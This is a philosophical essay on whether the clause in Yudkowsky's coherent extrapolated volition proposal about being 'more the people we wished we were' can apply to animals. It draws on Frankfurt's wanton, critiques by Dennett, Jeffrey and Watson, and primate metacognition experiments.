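# Frankfurt's wanton and whether animals have desires about their own desires

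## The clause about the people we wished we were

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for the goal that programmers should give a superintelligent AI, set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what human beings would want under certain improved conditions, and it would act only where those wants agree. It would not simply obey instructions or follow a list of moral rules that its programmers had written.

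One of the conditions is that we "were more the people we wished we were". This is easy to understand for someone who wants to be less jealous or more patient, but much harder to interpret for a chimpanzee or a rat. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that other animals want things but never want to have different wants. If he was right, the condition can't be applied to them.

The proposal grew out of a worry about writing values into a machine directly. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that learned to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A longer list of principles would still omit whatever its writers forgot, and would preserve their mistakes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a reference website to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence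 to pursue glorious deaths in battle if they had programmed it with their own values. CEV therefore refers the question of which values to use back to people. Yudkowsky meant it as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that would find out what procedure people would want next, and could then rewrite or replace itself. He was tentative about it, and remarked in the essay that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. *Positive Alignment* (2026) still lists CEV among the early versions of "indirect normativity", the approach in which designers specify a way of finding the right values and leave the values themselves open.

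### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky illustrates "extrapolated" with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses A and asks for that box, but you know the diamond is in B. If you give him box A, you do what he asked but don't help him.

Fred's *decision* is box A. His *volition*, in the essay's sense, is box B, because he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. To extrapolate a want is to model a version of the person who differs in some stated respect and see what that version chooses. With the boxes, the step is so small that we don't notice it and just say that Fred wants box B.

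Other questions require more extrapolation. Suppose Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, is asked what the code of a good AI should look like. He would need years of education before he could answer, and his answer might depend heavily on how those years went. Yudkowsky therefore grades extrapolations by *distance*, meaning how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky also uses *spread* for cases where nobody can predict what the extrapolated person would want, and *muddle* for cases where the person's wants contradict each other, as with someone who would refuse a banana if he had one and complain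 if he had none.

In principle, the AI would do all this with a detailed model of each person's mind. It would try to approximate what would happen if someone upgraded your mind by adding new knowledge, having you think for a year, or letting you grow up for another fifty years and seeing what your opinions became.

### The four conditions

The upgrades come under four headings.

- We "knew more". This is Fred and the boxes: add the missing fact and see what he asks for.
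- We "thought faster". Yudkowsky stretches this to cover thinking better as well. Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks. Another week of thought would show her a neat way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, and she would prefer that.
- We "were more the people we wished we were". People have parts of themselves that they would change if they could, and the AI should take account of the change.
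- We "had grown up farther together". The AI should not model the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. People shape each other, and some of that shaping makes them kinder.

The AI then looks for agreement among the people it has extrapolated. It considers how strong and settled their wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong and settled wish in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one in 60%. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, once extrapolated, might want not to be turned into paperclips, while no agreement emerges on pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of pizza toppings alone.

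### Wanting things we don't want to want

The third condition, "the clause" from here on, rests on Yudkowsky's observation that any given human is "inconsistent under reflection". People who look hard at themselves will find something they would rather be without.

Another example with Fred illustrates this. He has decided to murder Steve. Asked why, he says that Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. If we could look inside Fred's mind, we would find that this is a rationalisation, and that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him. We would also find that Fred believes hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody.

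Yudkowsky then extrapolates Fred's future. Fred will eventually stop believing in the celestial beings, which are an island myth, but his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years. So the next step is to model Fred with less hatred. That Fred repudiates the killing and is horrified at the man he used to be. Yudkowsky concludes that Steve's murder is Fred's decision but no part of his volition. He rates this a medium-distance extrapolation, and adds that if people routinely altered their own minds, we would probably think it as short a step as the one with the boxes.

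Giving Fred better information about Steve might not save Steve, because Fred could know a great deal about him and still hate him. Steve is saved by reducing Fred's hatred, and the only justification for reducing it is that Fred himself wishes he hated no one. If Fred were content with his hatred, reducing it would impose someone else's idea of a better Fred.

Yudkowsky considers a designer who proposes to extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred, and asks where the designer got the judgment that compassion is better. He answers that it came from a human mind, and that the AI should look for it there, as part of "our wish to be better people". Likewise, he thinks an AI can find out what "wiser" means only by starting from your present judgment of wisdom and working upward, perhaps in several rounds. *Position* (2026), which would rather build AI on fixed requirements such as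 honesty and accuracy, criticizes CEV as "volitional all the way down", because the standard of correctness is still what humanity would want. That is a fair description, and Yudkowsky intended it. For the clause, this means that the direction in which a creature is to improve has to come from the creature itself.

"We may want things we don't want to want", the essay continues, describing two levels of wanting. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to eat, sleep or smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. A smoker who reaches for the packet has a first-order desire. If she also wishes she did not crave cigarettes, she has a second-order desire, and the two can conflict for years. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), which uses the phrase "preferences over preferences", gives the example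 of people who find racist or sexist instincts in themselves and want to be rid of them. Fred's case is similar, though hatred is an emotion and not only a desire. Wanting harm to come to Steve is a large part of hating him, so a wish to hate no one includes a wish not to want such harm.

### A want and a fact, or a wish about oneself

The conditions differ in what they require. "Knew more" requires only a want and a fact. For example, Fred wants a diamond, and the diamond is in box B. He doesn't need an opinion about his liking for diamonds, or even to have noticed it. The same is true of a dog that digs for a bone in the wrong corner of the garden, which would dig in the right corner if it knew where the bone was. "Thought faster" requires little more, since Yudkowsky means straightforward extensions of thinking that already goes on.

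These two conditions can also be judged against something outside the person. *Position* makes the related point that accuracy and competence, which CEV's conditions of knowing more and thinking faster presuppose, can be checked against the world today. Opening box B would show that the diamond is there, whatever Fred thinks, but no similar check would show what sort of person Fred ought to become.

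The clause starts from a wish about oneself, though not necessarily one the person already has. Yudkowsky also mentions things we *wouldn't* want to want if we knew more and thought faster, so the AI may apply the other conditions first and then look for the wish. This makes the clause considerably broader, but the wish must still arise at some point in the process and develop from what the creature already is.

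*Recognising the importance of preference change* argues that the other conditions may depend on second-order desires too. Many fields define a person's idealised preferences as those she would have with full information, rational reflection, no pressure and plenty of time. But a demand for information and reflection is itself a preference about preferences, and not everyone shares it. Some people feel that their true wants appear in the emotional and unplanned parts of life, and they might not accept a calm, well-informed version of themselves as an authority on what they want.

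This is a good argument against automatically deferring to the extrapolated person, but it does not remove the difference between the conditions. An AI can work out which box a better-informed Fred would choose even if Fred does not care about being well informed, but it cannot work out who Fred wishes he were if he has no such wish and would never form one.

### Which desires to count

The essay does have a reply to people who distrust their extrapolated selves. After the four conditions, it adds the requirement that our volition be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", meaning that the AI should consider only the desires and traits that we would want it to consider. Yudkowsky treats this separately because the AI has to settle whether Fred wants a given desire included before it can settle what the extrapolated Fred wants.

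This later phrase is easy to confuse with the clause, but it concerns whether a desire should have any influence, not the person Fred would like to be. A football supporter may be happy to want his club to win every match and still think that this desire should not influence the future of humanity. The clause would leave his desire unchanged, but the later phrase would exclude it. Yudkowsky includes both when he explains why people who now disagree might come to agree. The process could remove two sources of disagreement: impulses that would matter less in the people we wished we were, and decisions that we would not want our extrapolated volitions to include.

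Both requirements still depend on a person's attitude towards his own desires. If a creature has desires but no attitudes towards them, the AI has no basis for applying either requirement.

### Self-knowledge and self-control

Arbital's later summary words the conditions differently. It describes humans who know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does while considering all the arguments, and know themselves perfectly, with "better self-control or self-modification ability". It leaves out the conditions about being the people we wished we were and growing up together. A companion article, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, presents the idea as a theory of what "right" means. It also has people imagine that they understood themselves better and had more self-control.

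This seems to be a real change. Self-knowledge and self-control are abilities, and we can describe an ability without mentioning a wish to be different. An animal that waits for a larger piece of food shows a kind of self-control. If the later wording were the whole condition, animals might meet it fairly easily.

But the wish comes back as soon as one asks what the abilities are for. In Arbital's example of self-knowledge, you campaign to have green shoes outlawed and believe that you do it out of the goodness of your heart. Then you see a printout of your emotions, full of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and you change your mind. Someone who was content to act out of bitterness would read the same printout and carry on campaigning. You change your mind because you do not want to be moved by bitterness. The difficulty is more obvious with self-control, since Arbital concedes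 that more of it raises the question of "which parts of the self normatively get to control which other parts". A smoker with perfect self-control could use it to give up cigarettes, or to keep smoking through a bad cough. Which of these is the self in control depends on which of her desires she wants to act on. The power to modify yourself is also useless unless you want to change something about yourself.

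The newer wording still depends on the second-order desire, but the 2004 text has the advantage of naming it.

### Whose wants

CEV, as it stands, does not extrapolate the wants of animals. Its extrapolation base, the set of beings whose wants the AI extrapolates, is living humans. Yudkowsky takes "humanity's billions as they exist today" and leaves them to decide in a later round whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, though he also names keeping chimpanzees in cages as something our descendants might see as a crime. Arbital defends the narrow base on the grounds that including mammals at the start could make a mistake permanent, that their extrapolated wants might be very strange, and that people who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, finds this inadequate because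 animals would count only so far as humans cared about them. He compares it to extrapolating only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built the AI, and hoping that they would be considerate towards everybody else. He would put all sentient beings in the base, though he allows that other reasons might outweigh his in practice.

If Moret is right about who belongs in the base, the AI would have to apply the conditions to pigs, monkeys and crows. Some of that is straightforward, at least in principle, because a pig has wants and there are facts it does not know. But whether the clause about the people we wished we were can apply to animals depends on whether any of them have desires about their own desires. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether monkeys, rats and birds can monitor their own memory and certainty, and it is an open question whether that ability amounts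 to such desires, or to anything close enough for the clause to apply.

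## Frankfurt's account of the wanton

Frankfurt's claim about animals is part of his account of what a person is, which he gave in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Watson (1982) reprinted the article in *Free Will* with an essay of his own that criticises it. Frankfurt thinks it conceivable that members of another species are persons and that some humans are not, so he looks for a difference between persons and other creatures that does not depend on species. He finds it in the will. He does not use choice or deliberation to draw the distinction, because he grants that some other animals seem capable of both.

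### From wanting to wanting to want

Frankfurt begins by pointing out how little we learn from the statement that someone wants to do something. It can be true of a man who feels nothing at the thought of doing the thing, who does not know that he wants to do it, or who also wants not to do it. It can even be true of a man who would rather die than do it. "Desire" here covers any inclination, strong or weak, conscious or not, and people can be wrong about what they desire.

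Most of these inclinations never lead to action. A man may want to sleep, to finish a letter and to go for a walk, but act on only one of these desires. Frankfurt reserves the word *will* for the desire that moves someone to act, or would move him if he acted, and also calls it the effective desire. A person's will can differ from his intention. If someone firmly intends to work all evening but watches television because that desire is stronger, his will is the desire to watch television.

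Frankfurt illustrates second-order desires with a physician who uses psychotherapy to treat drug addicts. The physician thinks he would help them better if he knew what it was like to crave the drug, so he wants to have the craving. He wants a real craving that inclines him at least a little towards taking the drug, not just the sensations that go with it. But he doesn't want to take the drug, and he may make sure beforehand that he couldn't get it if the craving came. Giving him the drug now would not satisfy any desire he has.

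Suppose a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him to act, not merely one desire among others. This is a second-order volition, a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will. Frankfurt argues that the man must already want to concentrate on his work, since nobody can coherently want to be moved by a desire he doesn't have. The physician, by contrast, can want to have the craving without having it at all.

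Frankfurt distinguishes persons by their second-order volitions, not by second-order desires in general. He calls an agent that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. He means only that the agent "does not care about his will", without the suggestion of recklessness or lust that the word has in ordinary English.

### The unwilling, wanton and willing addicts

Frankfurt explains the difference with three drug addicts. They all have the same physical addiction, and none of them can resist it.

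The unwilling addict hates his addiction, tries everything he can think of to overcome it, and fails every time. He has two conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and to refrain. He also wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. By wanting this he sides with one of his desires and disowns the other, although both are his. Frankfurt thinks this makes sense of a puzzling claim such an addict may make, that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug.

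The wanton addict craves the drug too, and he may also want to refrain, perhaps because of some conditioning. But he has no preference about which desire he acts on. Frankfurt won't call him neutral, since that would suggest he finds the two desires equally acceptable. The addict acts on whichever desire is stronger. He will be somewhat dissatisfied, because his other desire goes unmet, but he has not lost a struggle in the way the unwilling addict has. Frankfurt remarks that this addict may be an animal. On his view, a rat that wants the food at the end of a passage and fears the shock it once got there is in much the same position, since it does not mind whether it acts on hunger or fear.

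The willing addict is delighted to be addicted, and if his craving faded he would try to bring it back. Frankfurt thinks a person's will is free only if he can have whatever will he wants. The willing addict's will is not free, because he would crave the drug whether he liked it or not. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of university teaching notes, explains that his will matches his second-order volition but does not depend on it. Frankfurt still holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he has made the desire his own. He is as much a person as the unwilling addict. A second-order volition need not be admirable, and Frankfurt allows that someone may form one capriciously.

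The willing addict shows why contentment is poor evidence of a second-order volition. A dog's enjoyment of its dinner does not show that it wants to go on wanting dinners. But a lack of inner struggle does not show that the volition is missing, either. Frankfurt observes that some people are kind whenever they want to be kind, with no effort or forethought. When there is no struggle, a person who has the will he wants may behave exactly like a wanton. The difference would appear only when a desire changed or threatened to change, and the creature did something about it.

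### Reasoning well about means

A wanton need not be stupid or impulsive. The wanton addict may be very good at working out how to get the money, where to find a supplier and how to avoid the police. He can put off satisfying a desire, and drop a plan when he thinks of a better one. Frankfurt calls such an agent a rational wanton. The rational wanton considers which course of action would best serve his desires, but never whether he wants to have those desires or to be moved by them.

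On Frankfurt's account, a person must have reason, because only a rational creature can become critically aware of its own will and form a preference about it. But a creature can be highly rational and never use its reason this way, so Frankfurt says that the essence of being a person lies in will rather than reason.

A wanton can be rational, so clever behaviour in an animal does not show that it has desires about its own desires. A wanton could plan a route, choose the right tool and keep away from food until a stronger rival had gone. Waiting for a larger piece of food, which looks like self-control, might require only that the desire for the larger piece be stronger than the desire for the smaller one.

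### Lacking volitions and lacking second-order desires

Frankfurt's definition of a wanton covers two kinds of creature. One has no second-order desires at all. The other has second-order desires like the physician's but does not care which of its desires it acts on. Frankfurt thinks this second kind is unlikely but logically possible. In a footnote he concedes that wantons of this kind "differ significantly from brute animals" and that for some purposes it would be better to call them persons. He says his usage is somewhat arbitrary and that he adopts it mainly because it makes some of his points easier to state.

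Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons. He also makes a stronger claim about animals, writing that none except man appears to have the capacity for "reflective self-evaluation" that people show when they form second-order desires. This claim is stronger because an animal could lack second-order volitions and still wish it were rid of some desire.

The clause in CEV about the people we wished we were depends on this further claim. Consider a man who never acts on his envy but is ashamed of it and wishes it would go away. He has a second-order desire, but no question arises about which desire should move him, because his envy never moves him. An AI could still model him with less envy, as Yudkowsky models Fred with less hatred. The clause can also apply to second-order volitions, which are a kind of second-order desire, but it does not require them. An animal could therefore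 be a wanton and the clause could still apply to it, as long as it had some second-order desire.

A second-order desire would satisfy Yudkowsky's clause, however, only if it concerned what the creature wants to be like. The physician wants the craving as an aid to his work, and it would be odd to say that having it would make him more the person he wished he was. Frankfurt also describes people as "wanting to be different, in their preferences and purposes", which is closer to the clause than any of his technical terms.

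Frankfurt offers very little evidence that animals lack desires about their own desires. He cites no experiments or field observations. He starts from the assumption, which he says we all share, that no member of another species is a person. He therefore expects that whatever is essential to persons will be something we believe, "rightly or wrongly", to be uniquely human. Later he argues that his theory has the advantage of explaining why we are reluctant to say that animals have free will. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm had proposed that a free act is caused by the agent and not by any earlier event. Frankfurt objects that Chisholm gives us no reason to deny that a rabbit can act this way.

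These arguments show only that the theory agrees with common opinion, and common opinion about animals could be wrong. If someone discovered a chimpanzee that wished it were less jealous and did not want jealousy to move it to act, Frankfurt would have to admit that the chimpanzee was a person, but he would not have to change his definition of a person. More than thirty years later, Frankfurt (2005) still called it only a "strong likelihood" that no other animal worries about what it is really like.

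### Dennett on acting upon oneself

Daniel Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), gives a reason to think Frankfurt was right about animals. The last of his six conditions for being a person is a special kind of consciousness, which he explains using Frankfurt's second-order volitions. He argues that a second-order desire would be empty if the agent could not act on it. To act on it, agents must treat themselves as they would treat somebody else, by schooling, arguing with, threatening or bribing themselves in the hope of coming to want something different. This requires them to ask themselves what they really want and why, and to be able to answer. Dennett thinks this can happen only consciously, in a dialogue with oneself, and that this kind of consciousness depends on the capacity for verbal communication. He says he can think of no plausible counterexample to the view that all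 non-human animals are wantons.

Dennett once thought that every thought about a thought requires language, but he changed his mind after asking people for examples of animals that seemed to have such thoughts. One correspondent had a dog that wanted the chair he was sitting in. The dog scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have meant him to believe something false, but Dennett points out that she may have learned only that scratching brings people to the door.

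Even if the dog did intend to deceive, her desire would have been about her owner's beliefs, whereas Frankfurt's second-order volitions are about one's own will. The same distinction applies to people. *Preference over preferences*, an economics paper, gives the example of parents who wish that their child preferred homework to television. The parents have a desire about a desire, but they might have no opinion about their own desires.

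Dennett's argument would exclude animals that cannot speak, but it wrongly assumes that inner dialogue is the only way to act on a second-order desire. A smoker who wants to crave cigarettes less can also stop going to the café where she always craves them. She may talk herself into it first, but the change in her desires comes from staying away. Frankfurt is also more permissive than Dennett about consciousness, because he allows that a person may be unaware of her desires, including second-order ones. On his account, an animal without language could in principle have a second-order desire, although it would be hard for us to find out.

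### Jeffrey's preferences among preferences

In his 1974 article *Preferences among Preferences*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more formal way of expressing Frankfurt's idea. A preference compares two things, and Jeffrey suggested that those things can themselves be preferences.

Take a smoker. Let S stand for "she smokes" and A for "she abstains", and let X > Y mean that she prefers X to Y. If she would rather smoke but wishes she felt otherwise, she has these two preferences:

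S > A

(A > S) > (S > A)

The first line ranks two things she might do. The second ranks two preferences she might have, and puts the preference for abstaining above the preference for smoking. The lines are consistent, because she would contradict herself only if she held both S > A and A > S. For a willing addict, the second line would read (S > A) > (A > S). A wanton would have only a first line.

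If a preference is whatever settles the choice, the second line expresses a second-order volition. It does not fit the physician, who wants to feel some inclination towards the drug but does not want to prefer taking it. A person can still have a desire that other desires outweigh, but a ranking of two options shows only which one the person prefers.

The second line is also hard to defend if the smoker is fully rational. Suppose her preference affects only whether she smokes. If she prefers to smoke, she will smoke, which is what she prefers. It seems that she ought to be glad to have this preference, and then the second line is a mistake. To defend it, we have to say that something else matters to her. Perhaps she cares about what sort of person she is, apart from what she does. Or perhaps the first line describes only how strongly cigarettes attract her, and her opinion of smoking is a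 separate matter.

### Whether a second-order desire is only another desire

Gary Watson bases his criticism of Frankfurt on the difference between what attracts someone and what she thinks good. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks why a second-order volition should have any special authority. The unwilling addict wants to be moved by his desire to refrain, but this volition is itself a desire, so it only adds another desire to the conflict. The addict might not care about it. He could be a wanton about his own second-order volitions and let the strongest prevail. If the volition counts as truly his only when a third-order desire supports it, then the third-order desire will need the support of a fourth, and so on without end.

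Frankfurt anticipated this regress. He wrote that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" prevent someone from refusing to side with any desire until he has formed another one above it, and that continuing like this would lead toward his destruction as a person. But he argued that the series can end without being cut off arbitrarily. When someone commits himself without reservation to being moved by his desire to work, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If asked whether he wants to have this volition, he can properly answer that the question does not arise.

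Watson found Frankfurt's appeal to decisive commitment unhelpful. If a decisive commitment just means that the person refuses to go any higher, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment really does settle which desire is the person's own, then the orders of desire do not settle it. People can commit themselves directly to a course of action, without any higher-order desire. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also thinks Frankfurt's answer seems makeshift. He compares it to Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which kept paradoxes out of logic by prohibiting certain statements that refer to themselves.

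In later essays, Frankfurt described a person who has identified with a desire as *wholehearted*, meaning that his will is undivided, and he explained wholeheartedness in terms of *satisfaction*. To be satisfied with your desires is to have no active interest in changing them. Satisfaction is not another desire, so nobody has to ask whether the person wants it, and the regress never begins. A cow has no interest in changing its desires either, so to exclude it Frankfurt added that the lack of interest must come from the person's having some understanding of his own state of mind. This is a better reply than the one he gave in 1971 because it explains what stops the series, but it does not make it any easier for an animal to qualify.

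Watson's own proposal is to distinguish wanting something from valuing it. A woman whose child will not stop screaming has a sudden urge to drown the child in the bath, but sees no good at all in doing so. A squash player who is losing badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, but places no value on the opponent's injury. A person's values are, roughly, the aims and principles that he would say, in a calm and honest moment, make for a good and defensible life. Watson thinks people normally begin by asking which action is most worth doing. Their answer gives them a reason to want the matching desire to prevail. On this view, the smoker wishes she didn't want cigarettes because she judges that smoking is not worth the harm it does her.

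This seems right about Fred, whose wish to hate nobody matters to us because it agrees with what he believes about killing. A passing urge to be less hateful, with no opinion behind it, would be a poor guide to the man he wished he was. So an AI applying the clause would have to find out which of his wishes about himself he would stand by, rather than just follow the highest-order desire it could find in his mind.

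Watson's later introduction to *Free Will* raises a problem about where second-order desires come from. He suggests that the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members from birth, might have second-order volitions and always act on them. Frankfurt's account gives us no reason to think that anything is wrong in that case. The problem also matters for the clause, because Yudkowsky wants the direction of improvement to come from the person, and someone else may have planted a wish that feels entirely like the person's own.

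Watson's account does little to support the idea that animals are more than wantons. He writes that "the Brutes" act from appetite and perhaps passion and have no system of values, "or so we normally think". Like Frankfurt, he is reporting a common assumption. His distinction between valuing and wanting would also be harder to test than the presence of second-order desires. Valuing something partly means being disposed to pursue it, and he admits that it will not be easy to tell valuing from wanting by behaviour. To find a second-order desire, we can at least look for a creature that does something in order to acquire, keep or lose a desire, though this is only a rough guide.

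### Whether the account is too narrow

Some defenders of the view that chimpanzees can act autonomously object that theories with two levels of desire exclude too many ordinary human acts. These theories require an autonomous act to come from a desire that the agent endorses at a second level. A shopper who picks up a snack without ever having reflected on his liking for snacks does not meet this requirement, and neither does a man who cheats on his wife while truly wishing that he were not that sort of man. Most people would say that both acted autonomously. The same critics point out that a strong first-order desire might produce the endorsement. An addict's craving could be powerful enough to make him approve of it, and his approval would then not be evidence that he was independent of it.

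Frankfurt can accept the cases of the shopper and the husband. His article defines persons and freedom of the will, and he says that adults often act wantonly, on desires about which they have no second-order volitions. The shopper is still a person, since he surely cares about some of his other desires. The husband resembles the unwilling addict. The objection about cravings is more serious, because Frankfurt places no restriction on how people form their second-order volitions. His 1971 article has no answer to this objection or to Watson's related worry about *Brave New World*.

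The critics are also right that Frankfurt made an empirical claim about animals without empirical support. Their own account of autonomy requires less than his. They count an action as autonomous if the agent starts it intentionally, understands what it is doing, and is free of controlling influences such as threats, manipulation or uncontrollable rage. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and a substantial amount of each is enough. They think chimpanzees often meet these conditions, for instance when one carries a suitable tool a long way to where it will need it.

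This may well be the better account of autonomy. It is unfair to judge chimpanzees by a standard that many human actions would fail, and there may be good moral reasons to respect the choices of an animal that meets the account's lower standard. But all three conditions concern how a chimpanzee comes to do what it wants, so a chimpanzee could meet them all without ever wishing that it wanted something else.

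## What self-monitoring is, and how it differs from wanting to be different

A smoker who wishes she did not crave cigarettes must at least be aware of the craving, be against it, and have some idea of being without it, or she would have nothing to wish for.

People can notice a state in themselves without wanting to change it. Plenty of smokers notice their craving and have no opinion about it. Disliking a state is also different from wanting to be different. A rat that runs from a cat is frightened, and the fear fades once it is safe, but the rat only needs to want distance from the cat. A man who takes a pill for his nerves before a speech wants to face the same audience without the fear, so he must have some idea of himself as calm.

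On Frankfurt's account, registering a desire doesn't require words or even consciousness. But a wish to change a desire has to be about the desire itself. Eating makes a dog less hungry, but the dog only has to want the food, not to want to be less hungry.

Most research on self-monitoring in animals concerns metacognition, the ability to keep track of what one remembers or how sure one is, rather than desires about one's own desires.

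### Monitoring and control

In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, the philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) defines metacognition as a set of abilities for monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive activity. She means activity that aims at information, such as remembering, learning or telling two things apart. A student who tries to recall a definition and finds that she can't is monitoring her memory. When she goes back to the textbook as a result, she is controlling her learning.

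Being good at a task is different from being good at monitoring it. The philosopher Gary Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, imagines two people, Sherry and Shirley, who judge whether patterns on a screen are dense or sparse. Sherry gets more of them right, but Shirley is better at telling which of her own answers are right, so Shirley is the better metacogniser. This skill also differs from general self-confidence, because someone who is sure of everything will be sure of her mistakes too.

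The usual animal experiments on metacognition test memory and perception, not desire. The psychologists Perner and Dienes, in *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?*, would define metacognition more broadly, as cognition about cognition, and they count desires and emotions as cognition. Noticing one's own craving would qualify on their definition, but an animal that noticed its cravings might still not mind having them.

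Wanting to know something comes closer to a wish about oneself. A woman who has lost her keys may notice that she doesn't know where they are, dislike this, and want to know. She wants a change in her own mind, but only in what she knows. Finding the keys would leave her character and her other desires as they were.

### The decline option

The best-known experiments let an animal skip difficult questions. In a typical version, a macaque monkey looks at a pattern on a screen and presses one symbol if it is dense and another if it is sparse. A right answer earns food, and a wrong answer brings a time-out before the next trial. A third symbol, the decline option, lets the monkey skip the trial, in some versions for a small sure reward. Most macaques decline more often as the patterns become harder to classify (Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*). People do much the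 same, and they say they skipped a trial because they felt unsure. It is natural to suppose that the monkeys skip for the same reason.

But a monkey could behave like this without knowing anything about its own uncertainty. Suppose that a right answer earns 10 raisins, that a time-out is as unwelcome as losing 10 raisins, and that declining earns 3. If the monkey is right with probability *p*, pressing an answer is worth on average

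10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

raisins. This is more than 3 only when *p* is above 0.65. The monkey doesn't need to know *p* or do the sum. Over many trials it can learn how well pressing has paid when a pattern looked clearly dense or sparse, when it looked fairly clear, and when it looked borderline.

| How the pattern looks | Right answers per 100 | Average for pressing | Average for declining | Better choice |
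|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95 | 9 | 3 | Press |
| Fairly clear | 75 | 5 | 3 | Press |
| Borderline | 55 | 1 | 3 | Decline |

With 100 trials of each kind, a monkey that always answered would be right 75% of the time and earn 1,500 raisins. A monkey that declined the borderline patterns would be right on 85% of the trials it attempted and earn 1,700. The second monkey would seem to know when it didn't know the answer, but it would have used only the strength of the evidence on the screen and the average payoff.

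If time-outs carried no penalty, pressing would be worth 9.5, 7.5 or 5.5 raisins, and the same monkey would never decline, although it would make just as many mistakes on borderline patterns. Carruthers and Williams cite a similar result in capuchin monkeys, which used the decline option poorly when a guess had a 50% chance of success and better when experimenters offered six possible answers. That fits their view that the monkeys are weighing risk. But a monkey that knew it was uncertain would also have more reason to decline when guessing became riskier, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

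### Designs that remove the learned cues

The raisin-counting monkey has learned what reward each response brings for each kind of pattern, so a better experiment has to prevent this learning or make it useless. Proust sets out rules that the psychologist Robert Hampton proposed in 2009. Experimenters must be able to score the animal's accuracy on a task, and that accuracy must vary. The animal also needs a further response that regulates how it does the task and helps it, for example by letting it decline tests it would have failed. Experimenters can check whether declining helps by sometimes withholding that option and comparing the animal's accuracy on these forced trials with its accuracy on the trials it chose to take.

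Hampton's remaining rules are about other explanations for the animal's behaviour. In decline-option experiments, there are three main things to rule out.

- **Reward for the decline response itself.** If declining always brings food or an escape from a time-out, the animal may come to like the decline symbol and press it whenever neither answer attracts it more strongly. Experimenters can withhold feedback until the animal has finished several trials, so that it can't link a particular press to a particular outcome. They can also have it accept or decline before the possible answers appear, so that declining has nothing to compete with.
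- **Visible cues to difficulty.** Borderline patterns look different from clear ones, and a monkey can learn to press the third symbol for "middling" just as it learned to press the first for "dense". Experimenters can find out whether it still declines sensibly with new pictures and new kinds of task. Memory tests are useful here, since an animal may remember a picture on one trial and forget the same picture on another.
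- **Reaction-time cues.** An animal that wavers between two answers can learn to decline whenever its arm is slow to move. As Comstock points out, it would then be reading its body and not its mind. An early choice to accept or decline removes this cue, because the animal hasn't yet hesitated over the answers. A bet placed after the answer doesn't, since the animal may have noticed how long it took.

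Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, conclude from two decades of such work that researchers now agree that simple learned associations cannot fully explain what primates do. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, had already argued that associations explained some of the important results poorly. Subias and colleagues add that people may also rely on outside cues when they judge their own certainty, so it may be a mistake to dismiss an animal's performance whenever the animal could have used such a cue. This is a good reason to use the exclusions to find out which cues an animal relies on, but not to define metacognition.

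### Being uncertain and knowing that one is uncertain

Josef Perner has raised a problem that remains even after the learned cues are removed. An animal can be in a state, such as uncertainty, without knowing that it is. Most behaviour that seems to require this knowledge requires only the state.

Perner and Dienes explain this with the example of a meeting. To predict whether a colleague will come, you have to know whether she knows about it. To predict whether you will go yourself, you only have to know that it is taking place. You don't also have to know that you know. They apply the same reasoning to an experiment in which chimpanzees and young children could look through some tubes before choosing the one with the reward in it. Both looked more often when they had not seen which tube held the reward. Perner and Dienes argue that the chimpanzees explored because they didn't know where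 the reward was, and would choose once they did, so they had no need to know that they were ignorant.

The same is true of desires. You may need to know whether someone is hungry to predict whether she will go to the kitchen, but you only need to be hungry to go there yourself. So even if an animal pursues food very flexibly, that can't show that it has registered its own hunger.

Carruthers and Williams accept that the monkeys make flexible decisions and don't attribute the results to simple learned habits, but they argue that these decisions are about the world. On their account, a monkey facing a borderline pattern imagines pressing an answer, expects a time-out, and feels better about declining. In a memory test, a monkey that still remembers the picture expects to do well and takes the test, and one that has forgotten it does not. The monkey's choice depends on whether it has the memory,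 but it doesn't need to monitor whether it does. This explanation also works when the monkey has to decide before the answers appear, so that design doesn't solve Perner's problem.

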